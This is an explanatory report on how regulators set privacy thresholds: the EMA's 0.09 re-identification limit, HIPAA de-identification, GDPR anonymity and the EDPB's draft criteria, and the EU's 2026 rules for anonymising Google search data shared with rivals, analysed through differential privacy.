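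Organisations that use the 0.09 limit tend to justify it by citing an earlier user. Health Canada cites the EMA, and *Advancing data science in drug development through an innovative computational framework*, which describes a project for sharing trial data, cites both regulators. The figure comes from the habits of agencies that publish tables, not from an estimate of how much identification would harm a patient. Still, it has not risen in ten years, as values of ε might if agencies copied one another.

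### What the limit assumes about the attacker

The EMA asks companies to consider several plausible attackers, including an organisation with a financial motive, a journalist pursuing a well-known participant, an academic who wants to embarrass the publisher, and a reader who happens to recognise an acquaintance. But the risk calculation depends on the reference population, which the company chooses.

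When a company calculates risk, Health Canada lets it count the patients in the trial itself, in similar trials, or in a whole geographic area. Suppose the invented trial recruited one in twenty of the region's patients with the disease. The company could then treat the man in his seventies as one of about 20 such men, with a risk of 0.05, and publish his age band unchanged. This is reasonable if nobody knows who took part, but a neighbour who drove him to the clinic could still identify him with certainty. Differential privacy doesn't require choosing which group to count, because its bound holds even against an attacker who knows everyone else's full record.

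The limit also covers only the risk of someone attaching a name to a record, so it does not stop a reader from learning something that everyone in a group shares. K-anonymity has the same weakness. Stricter versions of it, called l-diversity and t-closeness, require sensitive facts to vary within each group, but the EMA discourages both because they restrict what researchers can infer. Unlike a privacy budget, the 0.09 limit does not add up risk across releases.

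The agency also doubts that differential privacy suits Policy 0070, "since the same documents will be made available to all users". That reason is weak, because the Census Bureau used differential privacy for tables it published for everybody. A better reason is that differential privacy requires any output to be almost as likely whether or not a given patient joined the trial, and a narrative about one patient's heart attack could hardly meet that requirement.

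### How companies apply the limit

Companies must submit a report on their anonymisation using a form that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) designed with Health Canada. In its *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), the agency asks for the risk before anonymisation, the target risk and the remaining risk, and the company attests that the form is accurate. EMA staff check whether the company followed the guidance consistently and send comments, but they do not formally endorse the method. The EMA publishes the anonymisation report with the clinical reports, so outsiders can examine it too.

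The limit is not binding, and a company may choose another threshold if it justifies the choice. For years most companies did not calculate a probability. They rated the risk as "low" or "very low" using their own criteria, which the guidance allowed. In the European Medicines Agency's *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070*, 26 of 29 ordinary products had such a qualitative assessment and only 2 had a quantitative one. For 28 of the 29, the company had simply blacked out text, which the agency considers more damaging to research than other techniques. The drug-services company Parexel counted only one quantitative assessment among the 11 procedures published in 2021.

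The agencies have since pushed companies harder to calculate risk. The 2024 form requires a company to justify using a qualitative method, and the EMA made the form mandatory in May 2025. The EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025) lists no change to the 0.09 threshold. The policy's scope also grew in May 2025. It now covers major extensions of a drug's approved uses and all new applications to market a drug, apart from generics and similar copies, according to the EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP) Questions and Answers (Q&As) on the External Guidance* (2025). The EMA and Health Canada are also piloting shared reviews, in which one agency checks a set of reports and both publish it.

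### An attack on a report that met the limit

In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, Branson, Good and colleagues (2020) tested whether the limit protects patients. They used the report of a trial of an eye drop for diabetic patients recovering from cataract surgery. One team anonymised the report until the upper end of the estimated range of risk was no more than 0.09, allowing for identifying details that its software might have missed in the text. A separate team then tried to name the 500 American participants.

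The attackers searched death records, social media, hospital data and other sources for about 145 hours and found six possible matches, or about 24 hours of work for each. Four came from death records and two from posts on Facebook and Reddit, and the attackers had low confidence in all of them. Nobody could check the matches, because drug companies do not receive participants' names. In earlier studies, 23% of suspected matches proved correct, which would mean one or two here. At a 9% success rate across all participants, the attackers would have identified 45 people.

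The result is encouraging but narrow, because it comes from one trial of a common condition and the attackers bought no commercial data. Some authors also had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Novartis, whose group included the trial's sponsor, or for Privacy Analytics, which anonymised the report. Branson and colleagues warn against applying the result to rare diseases or to companies that did not calculate the risk.

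The limit requires removing much more information from tables with one row per patient, which Policy 0070 does not yet require companies to publish. Privacy Analytics' *Should sponsors integrate risk-based anonymization* warns that releasing such tables publicly at 0.09 would mean removing most of the information. The firm sells anonymisation services, but the claim is plausible because each extra column splits patients into smaller groups.

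### The two routes under HIPAA

The Privacy Rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts how hospitals, insurers and their contractors use patients' data. The restrictions end once the data are de-identified, and the rule allows two methods for doing this. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published guidance on both in November 2012.

Under the Safe Harbor route, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, exact dates and most geographic detail. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, as Foley & Lardner's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* explains. It may keep only the year of a birth or hospital visit, and only the first three digits of a zip code, if the area they cover has more than 20,000 residents. These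 limits would have stopped Sweeney's identification of Governor Weld, which needed his full birth date and zip code.

Under the Expert Determination route, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine, without a set checklist, that the risk of identification is "very small" and document the reasoning. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), the expert chooses methods, applies them, and then tests whether the result meets that standard given who will receive the data. HHS requires no particular degree or certificate. Its Office for Civil Rights can ask for the documentation, but nobody has to approve the finding before the organisation shares the data.

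HHS also declined to define "very small" with a number, saying there is "no explicit numerical level of identification risk" that satisfies the rule, as quoted in the law firm Hunton's *HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*. HHS reasoned that the same data can be safe in one setting and risky in another, according to Epstein Becker Green's *OCR Publishes Guidance for De-Identifying PHI*. Experts have nevertheless borrowed figures from elsewhere, and readers sometimes mistake these for law. For example, *Assessing Local Differential Privacy for Compliance with the Personal Data Protection Law* (2026) attributes limits of 0.33 for trusted recipients and 0.09 or lower for public releases to the Privacy Rule, which contains neither.

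### Could an expert certify differential privacy?

Nothing in the rule prevents an expert from relying on differential privacy. According to Mondaq's *OCR Issues Guidance on Methods for De-Identification of PHI*, HHS lists perturbation (altering values) as an acceptable technique. Adding noise is a form of perturbation. But HHS does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether a differential privacy guarantee is enough by itself, or at what ε.

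An expert who wanted to rely on ε would need to turn it into a probability of identification. Suppose the expert borrows the 9% limit and starts with an attacker who is p sure that a certain record belongs to a certain person. The formula for worst-case belief then gives the largest acceptable ε:

ε = ln[(0.09/0.91) / (p/(1 − p))]

If an attacker starts with a 1% chance of identifying someone, ε can be at most 2.28. If the attacker starts at 5%, the limit is 0.63. Above 9%, no ε is small enough, because the attacker is over the risk limit before the release. A limit on the probability of identification therefore does not translate into a single ε. Israel's birth data has an ε of 9.98, far above both 2.28 and 0.63, so the expert could not certify it from ε alone. Measuring what the released table reveals might still justify a finding of "very small" risk.

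### Predictability, cost and ageing

Safe Harbor is the most predictable of these rules and the cheapest to follow. A hospital's lawyer can apply the list without a statistician and know in advance that the data will qualify. The list is crude, though, because it removes useful facts and leaves in risky ones. A researcher cannot study seasonal flu admissions with only the year, and an unusual occupation, which is not on the list, may identify someone. The zip code rule can also fail. A publisher has to replace the first three digits with 000 in areas with 20,000 residents or fewer, but New Hampshire had only one such area in the 2010 census, so anyone who knew that a patient lived in the state could work out that the hidden digits were 036.

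The evidence on Safe Harbor is fairly reassuring. Branson and colleagues cite a test in which researchers compared 15,000 hospital records that met the standard with a marketing database. They found 20 suspected matches, of which 2 were correct. A different attack targeted Washington State hospital data that did not follow either HIPAA route. It started from 81 news reports of people in hospital and produced 35 suspected matches, 8 of them confirmed. The news reports included details of individual cases that a marketing database lacks.

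Expert certification costs more than the checklist because someone has to analyse each dataset, and two competent experts may disagree about the same data. But an expert can keep the month of admission if the risk is low enough, or require more protection than the checklist does. The EMA's limit is only a little more predictable than expert certification, because companies still choose the reference population and which facts an attacker could know.

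All of these rules can become less protective as attackers gain access to more information. For example, 11 patients who share an age and sex can be told apart once they post the dates of their operations online. Safe Harbor accounts for this only if an organisation learns that its own data are identifiable. Experts can reconsider their findings, and although HHS sets no expiry date, Mondaq notes that experts often set time limits themselves. The EMA tells companies to keep track of new attack techniques and allow for them in future reports, but people may already have downloaded the old ones.

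## European data protection law: an "insignificant" likelihood with no number

The European Medicines Agency's 0.09 limit is a numerical version of a test that European privacy law states only in words. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers only personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A company can therefore keep, sell or reuse anonymous data without a legal basis under the GDPR, and the people the data came from have no right to a copy or to deletion. The same applies to an AI model trained on personal data, if the model itself is anonymous. Data are anonymous when the likelihood of identifying anyone is "insignificant", but neither the EU's courts nor its data protection regulators have set a number for that likelihood.

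### The 2014 opinion

EU regulators described how to test for anonymity in the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The Working Party was an advisory body of national data protection authorities. It considered whether a reader of the data could still single out one person's records, link records about the same person, or infer facts about someone, and rated common techniques against these risks:

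| Technique | Is singling out still a risk? | Is linking still a risk? | Is inference still a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding noise to records | Yes | May not | May not |
| k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |

Differential privacy was the only technique for which the Article 29 Working Party did not answer "yes" when it assessed whether singling out, linkability or inference was still a risk. The Working Party thought of it mainly as a way to answer researchers' queries. It advised data holders to log every query, because privacy losses add up, and to set an alert for when the privacy budget ran out. It gave no value for the budget and wrote that in most cases it could not recommend minimum parameters for any technique.

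The Article 29 Working Party also regarded even differentially private answers as personal data as long as the data holder kept the original records, which would have made differential privacy nearly useless for avoiding the GDPR. By that reasoning, Israel's synthetic birth table would be personal data because the ministry still has the registry. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) reports in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* that many consultants and practitioners concluded that data holders had to aggregate data and destroy the individual records to make it anonymous.

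### The Banco Popular case

The EU's highest court took a less absolute view in *Breyer* (2016), a case about whether a website operator that stores visitors' internet addresses holds personal data. The operator could not name the visitors itself, but it could use legal channels to get their names from internet providers, so the addresses could be personal data. The Court added that a method of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

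A later case concerned Banco Popular, a Spanish bank that failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed some comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the Board had not told them, and the privacy regulator for EU institutions agreed with them.

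*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) summarises the ruling of 4 September 2025, which held that pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify the people concerned. The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected their comments and knew who had written them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach to data protection law, in which the same file can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another.

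### Three criteria in a new draft

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Working Party, responded with draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the final version will replace the 2014 opinion. Public consultation closed on 30 October.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) adopt the Court's relative approach and confirm that the likelihood of identification need not be zero. A data holder must first decide for whom the data should be anonymous, then consider what those people could do. The possible attackers include neighbours, rogue employees, journalists, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies, though not all matter in every case. A contract that forbids identification is not enough by itself. A firm that processes data for a client must treat them as personal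 if the client can identify the people. Inside Privacy (2026) calls this striking, because the Banco Popular case itself involved sharing data with such a firm.

Holders can skip the analysis of individual attackers and ask whether anyone at all could identify people. This simplified approach is closer to differential privacy, which also makes no assumptions about what a particular attacker knows. Under either approach, the EDPB sets three criteria:

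1. No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of values that belongs to only one person.
2. No Linkage: nobody can match a record to one in another dataset that certainly or very probably concerns the same person.
3. No Inference: nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from the data.

Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If they fail one, the holder has to investigate whether the failure would let someone distinguish a person from others and treat that person differently.

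A detailed table with one row per person will usually fail the first criterion, because each added column makes a row more likely to be unique. A table of noisy counts has no individual records to isolate or match, so whether it passes depends mainly on the third criterion, which can be hard to meet even with totals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes the combined salaries of its six engineers, €550,000, while an internal report gives €480,000 for a team of five. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000.

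An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and could not have come from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. If a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain traits often default, and refuses a new applicant with those traits, the old records can still be anonymous. The same reasoning applies to Alice the smoker under differential privacy. The 2014 opinion did not make this distinction, and warned that an accurate average could expose someone who was not in the data if an attacker knew how far that person was from it.

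### With and without John Smith

Paragraph 71 of the draft explains how to tell whether an inference relies on a person's records. Ideally, the holder traces how the attacker made the inference. If an opaque algorithm makes that impossible, the holder can produce the data twice, once from all the original records and once without that person's. An inference that works only with the first version relies on the person's records. A holder who has deleted the originals can instead show that general knowledge would have supported the same inference.

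Footnote 43 restates the comparison in symbols. D is the original dataset, D′ is the same dataset without any data about a man called John Smith, and A is the anonymisation process. If an inference about Smith "works in the same way" for A(D) and A(D′), the EDPB attributes it to the population rather than to his data.

This is almost exactly the comparison in the definition of differential privacy. But differential privacy also uses ε and δ to limit the difference, and the EDPB sets no such limit. Footnote 44 adds only that the data should produce a "significantly different" belief about the person, one on which somebody might act, to count as personal.

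The condition about acting on a belief could lead to a number. Suppose that an insurer would put the chance that Smith has diabetes at 10% if his records were not in the data. The formula for worst-case belief gives the highest value the insurer could reach after the release:

| ε | Worst-case belief that Smith has diabetes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 4 | 86% |
| 8 | 99.7% |

If the insurer refuses anyone whose chance of illness is above 20%, an ε of up to 0.81 guarantees that the release cannot cause a refusal. If it refuses only people above 50%, the limit rises to 2.2. A regulator deriving ε from footnote 44 would therefore have to choose both a starting belief and the probability at which people act, because the draft specifies neither.

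The comparison is also hard to make because many anonymisation processes are random. A clinic's noisy count might be 413 with Smith's record and 409 without it purely because of the noise. The holder would have to run the process many times with and without the record, compare how often each result appears, and then do the same for other people and other inferences. A proof of differential privacy limits how much these frequencies can differ in every case at once, but the limit is weaker when ε is larger.

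The footnote is more precise about the privacy unit than many published guarantees. It describes removing all the data about Smith, so the unit has to be the person. A guarantee for each purchase, like the coffee stand's, would not be enough.

### How confident an attacker has to be

An attacker's conclusion can be correct and still not count as identification. In Example 20 of the draft, an attacker uses a dataset about a large organisation to infer every employee's salary, but gets only one right and can only guess which one. The EDPB concludes that this does not violate the No Inference criterion, because the attacker is not confident enough to treat anyone differently.

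But if the attacker can tell which inference is right, one correct inference is enough to show that a dataset is not anonymous, because the likelihood of identification must be insignificant for everyone in it. An average success rate is therefore a poor measure of anonymity. The US Census Bureau's attack on its 2010 tables did little better than guessing overall, but it was correct for 95% of the most exposed people. Under the EDPB's approach, the success rate for those people would matter more than the overall rate.

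Example 20 also shows that judging a release differs from judging the procedure that produced it. Differential privacy describes only the procedure, so it can permit publishing one random person's whole record out of a million, as in the earlier example, because each person's risk beforehand is tiny. The EDPB assesses the published data, and this release would fail because anyone could identify the person whose record was published.

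### The singling-out theorem

In their 2020 paper, *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim, a co-inventor of differential privacy, tried to determine mathematically which methods prevent singling out. They define an attack in which someone sees the released information and writes a description, such as "a woman born on 3 May who owns a tractor". The attack succeeds if the description fits exactly one person in the original data.

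A description can fit exactly one person in a dataset by chance. In a dataset of 365 people, "born on 3 May" does so about 37% of the time, and anybody could write it without seeing the release. Cohen and Nissim therefore count a description as a success only if it is so specific that a blind guess would almost never work. If a description fits a random member of the population with probability w, and the dataset has n people, a blind guess succeeds with probability at most n · w.

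They proved that differential privacy prevents this kind of attack. Take any one person in the data. If the data holder had left out that person's record, the release could not depend on it, and the attacker's description would fit the person with a probability of at most w. Including the record can multiply this by at most e^ε and add at most δ. Summing over all n people gives

Pr[singling out] ≤ n · (e^ε · w + δ)

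In a dataset of 10,000 people, with δ = 0 and a description that fits one person in a billion, a blind guess succeeds at most once in 100,000 attempts. At ε = 1, the limit on the success rate rises to about one in 37,000. At ε = 9.98, the value for the Israeli birth data, it is 22%. At ε = 19.61, the value for the US census, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. The theorem holds for any fixed ε as the descriptions become rarer, so it does not identify a safe ε for a particular dataset.

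By contrast, k-anonymity can fail the test. In a table with many columns, the five people in a group may share values so unusual that hardly anyone else in the population has them. An attacker can copy the group's description and add a condition that about one person in five meets, such as a birthday between the 1st and 6th of a month if the table shows only years of birth. The result fits exactly one of the five about 41% of the time. This contradicts the 2014 opinion, which held that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out but that differential privacy only might do so.

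The attack might be dismissed as guessing under Example 20, because the attacker learns no name and cannot tell whether the description worked. But without the release, the same description would have had almost no chance of working, so nearly all of the attacker's success came from the table. Whether 41% is enough confidence depends on a threshold that the EDPB has not set. Cohen and Nissim regard protection against their attack as necessary but not sufficient for anonymity, so their theorem does not prove that differentially private data are anonymous under the GDPR.

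### When a trained model is anonymous

The EDPB had already applied the "insignificant" standard to AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's data protection authority requested. The opinion concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model that imitates one person's voice can never be anonymous. Other models are anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, both the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident, are insignificant.

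Developers have a lot to gain from meeting this standard. If a company trains a model unlawfully but can show that the finished model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier breach does not affect its use. If personal data remain in the model, regulators have to decide case by case how far the breach affects later use. Another company that deploys the model should check whether the developer broke the law in building it.

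The EDPB lists the evidence that regulators may consider:

- how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data
- whether the training methods reduce identifiability, with differential privacy as the example
- audits and code reviews showing that the developer built the model as planned
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference and attempts to make the model repeat its training data
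- documents such as risk assessments, test reports and the ratio of training data to parameters.

Neither the presence nor the absence of any item on the list is conclusive. A public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. If a regulator cannot confirm that the measures worked, it can find that the developer has failed to meet its legal duty to demonstrate compliance.

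Differential privacy therefore supports a developer's case but does not settle it. The opinion specifies no ε, δ or privacy unit, although the strength of the evidence depends on all three. If an attacker accepts a 1% false-alarm rate, a guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0 limits membership inference to detecting 2.7% of the people in the training data. At ε = 8, the same calculation gives no limit below 100%.

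The EDPB warns that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. A differential privacy guarantee with a low ε would also limit attacks that nobody has invented yet. But because the standard protects "any data subject", the privacy unit would have to cover everything about one person, which is difficult if text about that person is scattered across thousands of web pages.

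### The British test and the Commission's proposal

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, also defines anonymity in words. It treats data as anonymous if the risk of identification is "sufficiently remote", and recommends assessing that risk by imagining a "motivated intruder", a determined and competent person without specialist skills. It accepts that differentially private results can be anonymous if they contain enough noise, but does not set a value of ε.

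*Anonymisation After SRB* (2026), a newsletter post on the draft EU guidelines, calls them "a good legal map but a poor engineering standard" and criticises them for lacking advice on when to use differential privacy or any other technique. The post proposes that data be presumed anonymous, unless a regulator shows otherwise, if the holder uses recognised methods, tests them and commissions an independent audit. CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from a think tank partly funded by large companies, argues that technical measures such as differential privacy should be the deciding factor, with contracts in support.

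The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, could provide a way to set such rules. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs. The proposed Article 41a of the GDPR would let the Commission specify criteria for deciding when pseudonymised data stop being personal data for certain recipients. Meeting the criteria would count as one element of proof, so the article would be weaker than a safe harbour.

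Article 41a would also be an awkward place for a limit on ε, because it covers records with the names replaced, not noisy statistics or trained models. The Commission could still choose thresholds of another kind, as it has for Google's search data under a different law. Criteria would give smaller organisations an affordable way to tell whether the law applies, since few can analyse every possible attacker. But the Commission would then help decide where a law protecting fundamental rights stops applying, and any fixed threshold could become too weak as attacks improve.

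The proposal is still being negotiated. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October, in *Digital rulebook* (2026), that member states had agreed their position. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them on privacy. The Commission will gain the power in Article 41a only if the Council and the Parliament both accept it.

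## Google's search data: privacy thresholds in a binding EU decision

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to share records of Europeans' searches with competing search engines, and specified how Google must first anonymise the records. The order contains several numerical thresholds, but none is a value of ε. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU law regulating the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers.

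Article 6(11) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to offer rival search engines its ranking, query, click and view data on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms", and to anonymise any personal data in the queries, clicks and views. European Law Blog's *Search queries and anonymisation* traces the data-sharing duty to the lawmakers' view that a gatekeeper's exclusive access to this data keeps competitors out of the market.

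Google handles around 90% of searches in Europe and learns from what people do next. Desfontaines's *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* gives the example of someone who searches for "grand prix", leaves the results within two seconds, searches for "grand prix attack" and settles on a chess video. Google learns from this that some people who type "grand prix" want a chess opening rather than motor racing. Rivals need such data for rare searches, not for common ones such as tomorrow's weather in Zürich. About 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new to it.

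The Commission decided that companies offering AI chatbots that search the web can get the data on the same terms as other search engines, because a chatbot's search component finds, indexes and ranks web pages as any search engine does. It rejected Google's argument that these chatbots are virtual assistants and have no right to the data. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of service there or, if it is younger, more than €50 million in investment.

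### Google's threshold of 30 users

In March 2024, Google began offering a dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It gave figures for a search result only if at least five signed-in users had viewed that result in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter.

These thresholds removed between 90 and 100% of unique queries and between 30 and 40% of all searches, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that reviewed most of the decision's text. The published version gives ranges to protect business secrets. In *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, Francis and Dewes (2026) estimated the losses at more than 99% of unique queries and 42% of all searches. The share is much higher for unique queries because a million searches for "weather" count as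 one unique query.

Only one company bought a licence, and it took just a small sample. Besides the privacy thresholds, the data's age and price also deterred buyers. The data were 4.5 months old on average, and a full quarter's data cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and published draft measures in April. In May, Google proposed an alternative in which a language model would replace each rare query with the most similar query that 30 users had typed.

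### One query under three methods

If three people in the past 13 months have searched for "bus from dundrum to red cow", a route between two places in Dublin, Google's 2024 method removes both the query and the record of which links they clicked. Under Google's May proposal, a rival would receive "dundrum to red cow" instead. The Commission used this substitution as an example of a change in meaning, although the software gave the two queries a similarity score of 0.97.

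The Commission's method works on each day's searches, one record at a time:

1. Google removes the user's account details, internet address and the time of the search, but keeps the date. It also removes the links in advertisements.
2. Software looks for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers, then splits the remaining text into single words. Google deletes the record unless more than 50 signed-in users have used every one of these terms in their searches over 13 months. Here "bus", "from", "dundrum", "to", "red" and "cow" would all pass.
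3. Google deletes the record if the query is longer than 95% of unique queries in the same language. The limit for English is between 50 and 75 characters, and this query has 27.
4. Google replaces the user's location with a region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people. At least 1,000 signed-in users who searched that day must share the same region, language and type of device. If fewer do, Google gives only the country, and if the country group is also too small, it deletes the record.
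5. Google links up to three successive queries if the user clicked on a suggestion or added to the previous text, for example by extending "bus from dundrum".

A rival would therefore receive the query as typed, with the date, region and type of device. It would also see which results appeared, which ones the user clicked on and roughly how long the user spent on them.

| | Google, 2024 | Google's proposal, May 2026 | Commission, July 2026 |
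|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the text | 30 users typed the whole query | The same, but with a substitute for rare queries | More than 50 users used each term, and the query is not too long |
| Unique queries that keep their wording | Under 10% | Under 10% over 13 months, by the Commission's estimate | 80–90% |
| Usual location | Country | Often only the European Economic Area | Region |
| The Dublin bus query | Deleted | Replaced | Released unchanged |

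The 1,000-user rule is a form of k-anonymity, but it covers only location, language and device. A group of 1,000 would give each user a re-identification risk of 0.001, by the calculation behind the European Medicines Agency's 0.09 limit. That figure holds only if the text of the query gives no clue to who typed it. Between 80 and 90% of unique queries over 13 months come from a single user, so an attacker who recognises the text may not need the other details to identify the user.

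### A definition of risk without numbers

In a consultation draft of joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR, the European Commission and EDPB (2025) explain why the Commission accepted some remaining risk. Under the draft, a gatekeeper should choose the method of anonymising search data that keeps the most useful information. It should alter the data first, and may then rely on contracts and security measures to reduce the remaining likelihood of identification.

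The duty to anonymise also protects only the people who search. In an example from the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must hide who searched for the footballer Kylian Mbappé but may share his name. The dataset therefore still contains personal data about other people, and the GDPR applies to the companies that receive it.

Google's lawyers argued that the data must already be anonymous under the GDPR when they leave Google, so that a recipient's promises cannot make up for weak anonymisation. The Commission instead requires the changes to the data to bring the risk down to a "residual" level, and the contracts to make it insignificant. The risk is more than residual if an attacker can do any of the following:

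- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of that person's searches with high certainty
- choose a random search and, with significant probability, identify the person who made it with high certainty
- identify a large number of people with high certainty by reasonably simple methods.

The Commission put no numbers on "significant probability", "high certainty" or "a large number". It set thresholds of 50 users, 95% of queries and groups of 1,000, but did not specify the level of risk they should achieve. Europe's drug regulator did the opposite, setting a limit on risk and letting companies decide how to meet it. The Commission's approach makes it easy to check whether Google complies, but leaves room to dispute whether a compliant dataset is safe.

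The EDPB's general draft on anonymisation, published the week before the decision, may be stricter. A query that only one person typed seems to fail the draft's No Record Isolation criterion, so it would need further justification. CIPL complained in July that EU authorities were considering what counts as anonymous in three parallel processes that were "not always in step".

### Contracts, audits and a bar on model training

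A company that receives the data must keep them in a separate computing environment and delete them after 13 months. It may not combine them with other records, pass them on or try to identify anyone, and even a failed attempt at identification breaches the contract.

The company may use the data only to improve its search service. A chatbot developer can use it to improve how its chatbot finds web pages, but may not train the underlying general-purpose language model on it. If the developer trains another model on the data, such as one that ranks results, it must test before deployment whether the model reproduces searches in a way that could expose someone. PPC Land's account of this test includes no pass mark.

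An independent auditor must confirm that the safeguards are in place before the company receives any data. A second audit follows within six months, then another every year, and the Commission can order more if it suspects a breach.

Google objected that recipients already hold searches by many of the same people and will inevitably combine the two datasets. It also argued that neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect a secret attempt to identify someone. Desfontaines replies that a company caught trying this would lose valuable data and the money it had invested in using them. This is a good reason to expect companies to comply, but it offers less reassurance about an employee who recognises a neighbour's search. The contracts address that risk by limiting and logging access. Auditors can check those controls, but not what the employee noticed.

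### The two-hour attack

In April, Google told a newsletter that its security team had linked searches processed under the Commission's draft rules to named people in less than two hours. Some of the searches revealed sensitive facts such as a pregnancy. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reports that Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist and prominent researcher on differential privacy, repeated the warning in a letter to the Commission.

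The Commission objected that the two hours were part of at least two months of testing, by 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts with a great deal of computing power. The testers faced none of the access controls that the contracts require. They also selected the most revealing records, so their results did not show how often an attack would succeed. Before applying the 50-user rule, Google found about 2,400 queries in a week of European data that contained both a name and an exact address. The Commission considered this a tiny share, and noted that some of the addresses might belong to doctors' offices rather than private homes.

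The Commission is right that a few chosen examples do not give a success rate. But the EDPB's general test requires protection for everyone in the data, so Google's search for the worst cases was closer to that test than to the three criteria the Commission used.

PPC Land reports that the Commission concluded none of Google's examples met the three criteria, but Desfontaines writes that the team changed the rules wherever Google's tests suggested a risk above the residual level. The April draft allowed locations as precise as a 3-square-kilometre map cell and required only 50 users to share the same location, language and device. The final version uses regions and groups of 1,000, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. The two-hour claim therefore applies to a weaker method than the one the Commission adopted.

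Two outside experts tested the draft for the Commission. They had asked Google for data on 11 February but could not use it until 8 April, eight days before the Commission published the draft. They concentrated on whether an attacker could work out which searches came from the same person. Linked searches exposed people in 2006, when the internet company AOL published search histories with a code number in place of each name. A reader could combine one user's searches about numb fingers, a local landscaper and a particular housing development to identify that person.

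In one experiment, a language model grouped searches that might have come from the same person. The experts then examined by hand the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many of the groups the model proposed were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anyone. Five is a small sample, although the experts chose the cases most likely to succeed.

The other experiment measured how often such a grouping was right. Among 1,000 searches, the success rate was as low as 10% for searches on similar topics and close to chance for unrelated ones. This is encouraging, because linking unrelated searches is what builds a profile of a person.

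Google noticed a mistake in the experts' results for very similar searches. They had reported a 20% success rate in a group of 5,000 searches, but that was the rate for a group of 50,000, and the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect its findings. That is probably true for most users, since Desfontaines puts 95% of them in groups of at least 25,000 people, which would produce 50,000 searches a day if each person made two. But the rule allows groups as small as 1,000 people, where an attacker could link similar searches more often. Google also objected that the tests concentrated on English and on searches made on the same day, whereas a recipient could compare 13 months of data.

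### Common words in rare combinations

The 50-user rule checks each term separately, so it can miss a combination that points to one person. For example, the invented query "bankruptcy advice dundrum chess club treasurer" could pass every test, because each word is common and the whole query has 46 characters. But the club has only one treasurer, so a member who saw the query might guess who typed it.

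The Commission replied that its software treats a full name or address as a single term, and that the other steps also reduce the risk. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* adds that a query can be unique without revealing its author. In this example, a creditor or another member could have typed the same words. Francis and Dewes give the example of a question about whether two cereal makers use genetically modified ingredients, which millions of people could have written. These replies hold for most queries, but not against an attacker who already knows that the treasurer has money problems.

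The figure of 50 is also hard to justify. Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon, in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, criticised the April draft for relying on rules of thumb instead of a formal privacy model, which would state what protection people get. Neither PPC Land nor Desfontaines reports a calculation that derives 50 users from an acceptable level of risk. According to PPC Land, the Commission found that a threshold of 100 would still remove between 10 and 20% of unique queries, fewer than ten percentage points more than a threshold of 50. A stricter threshold might therefore have left rivals with only slightly less data.

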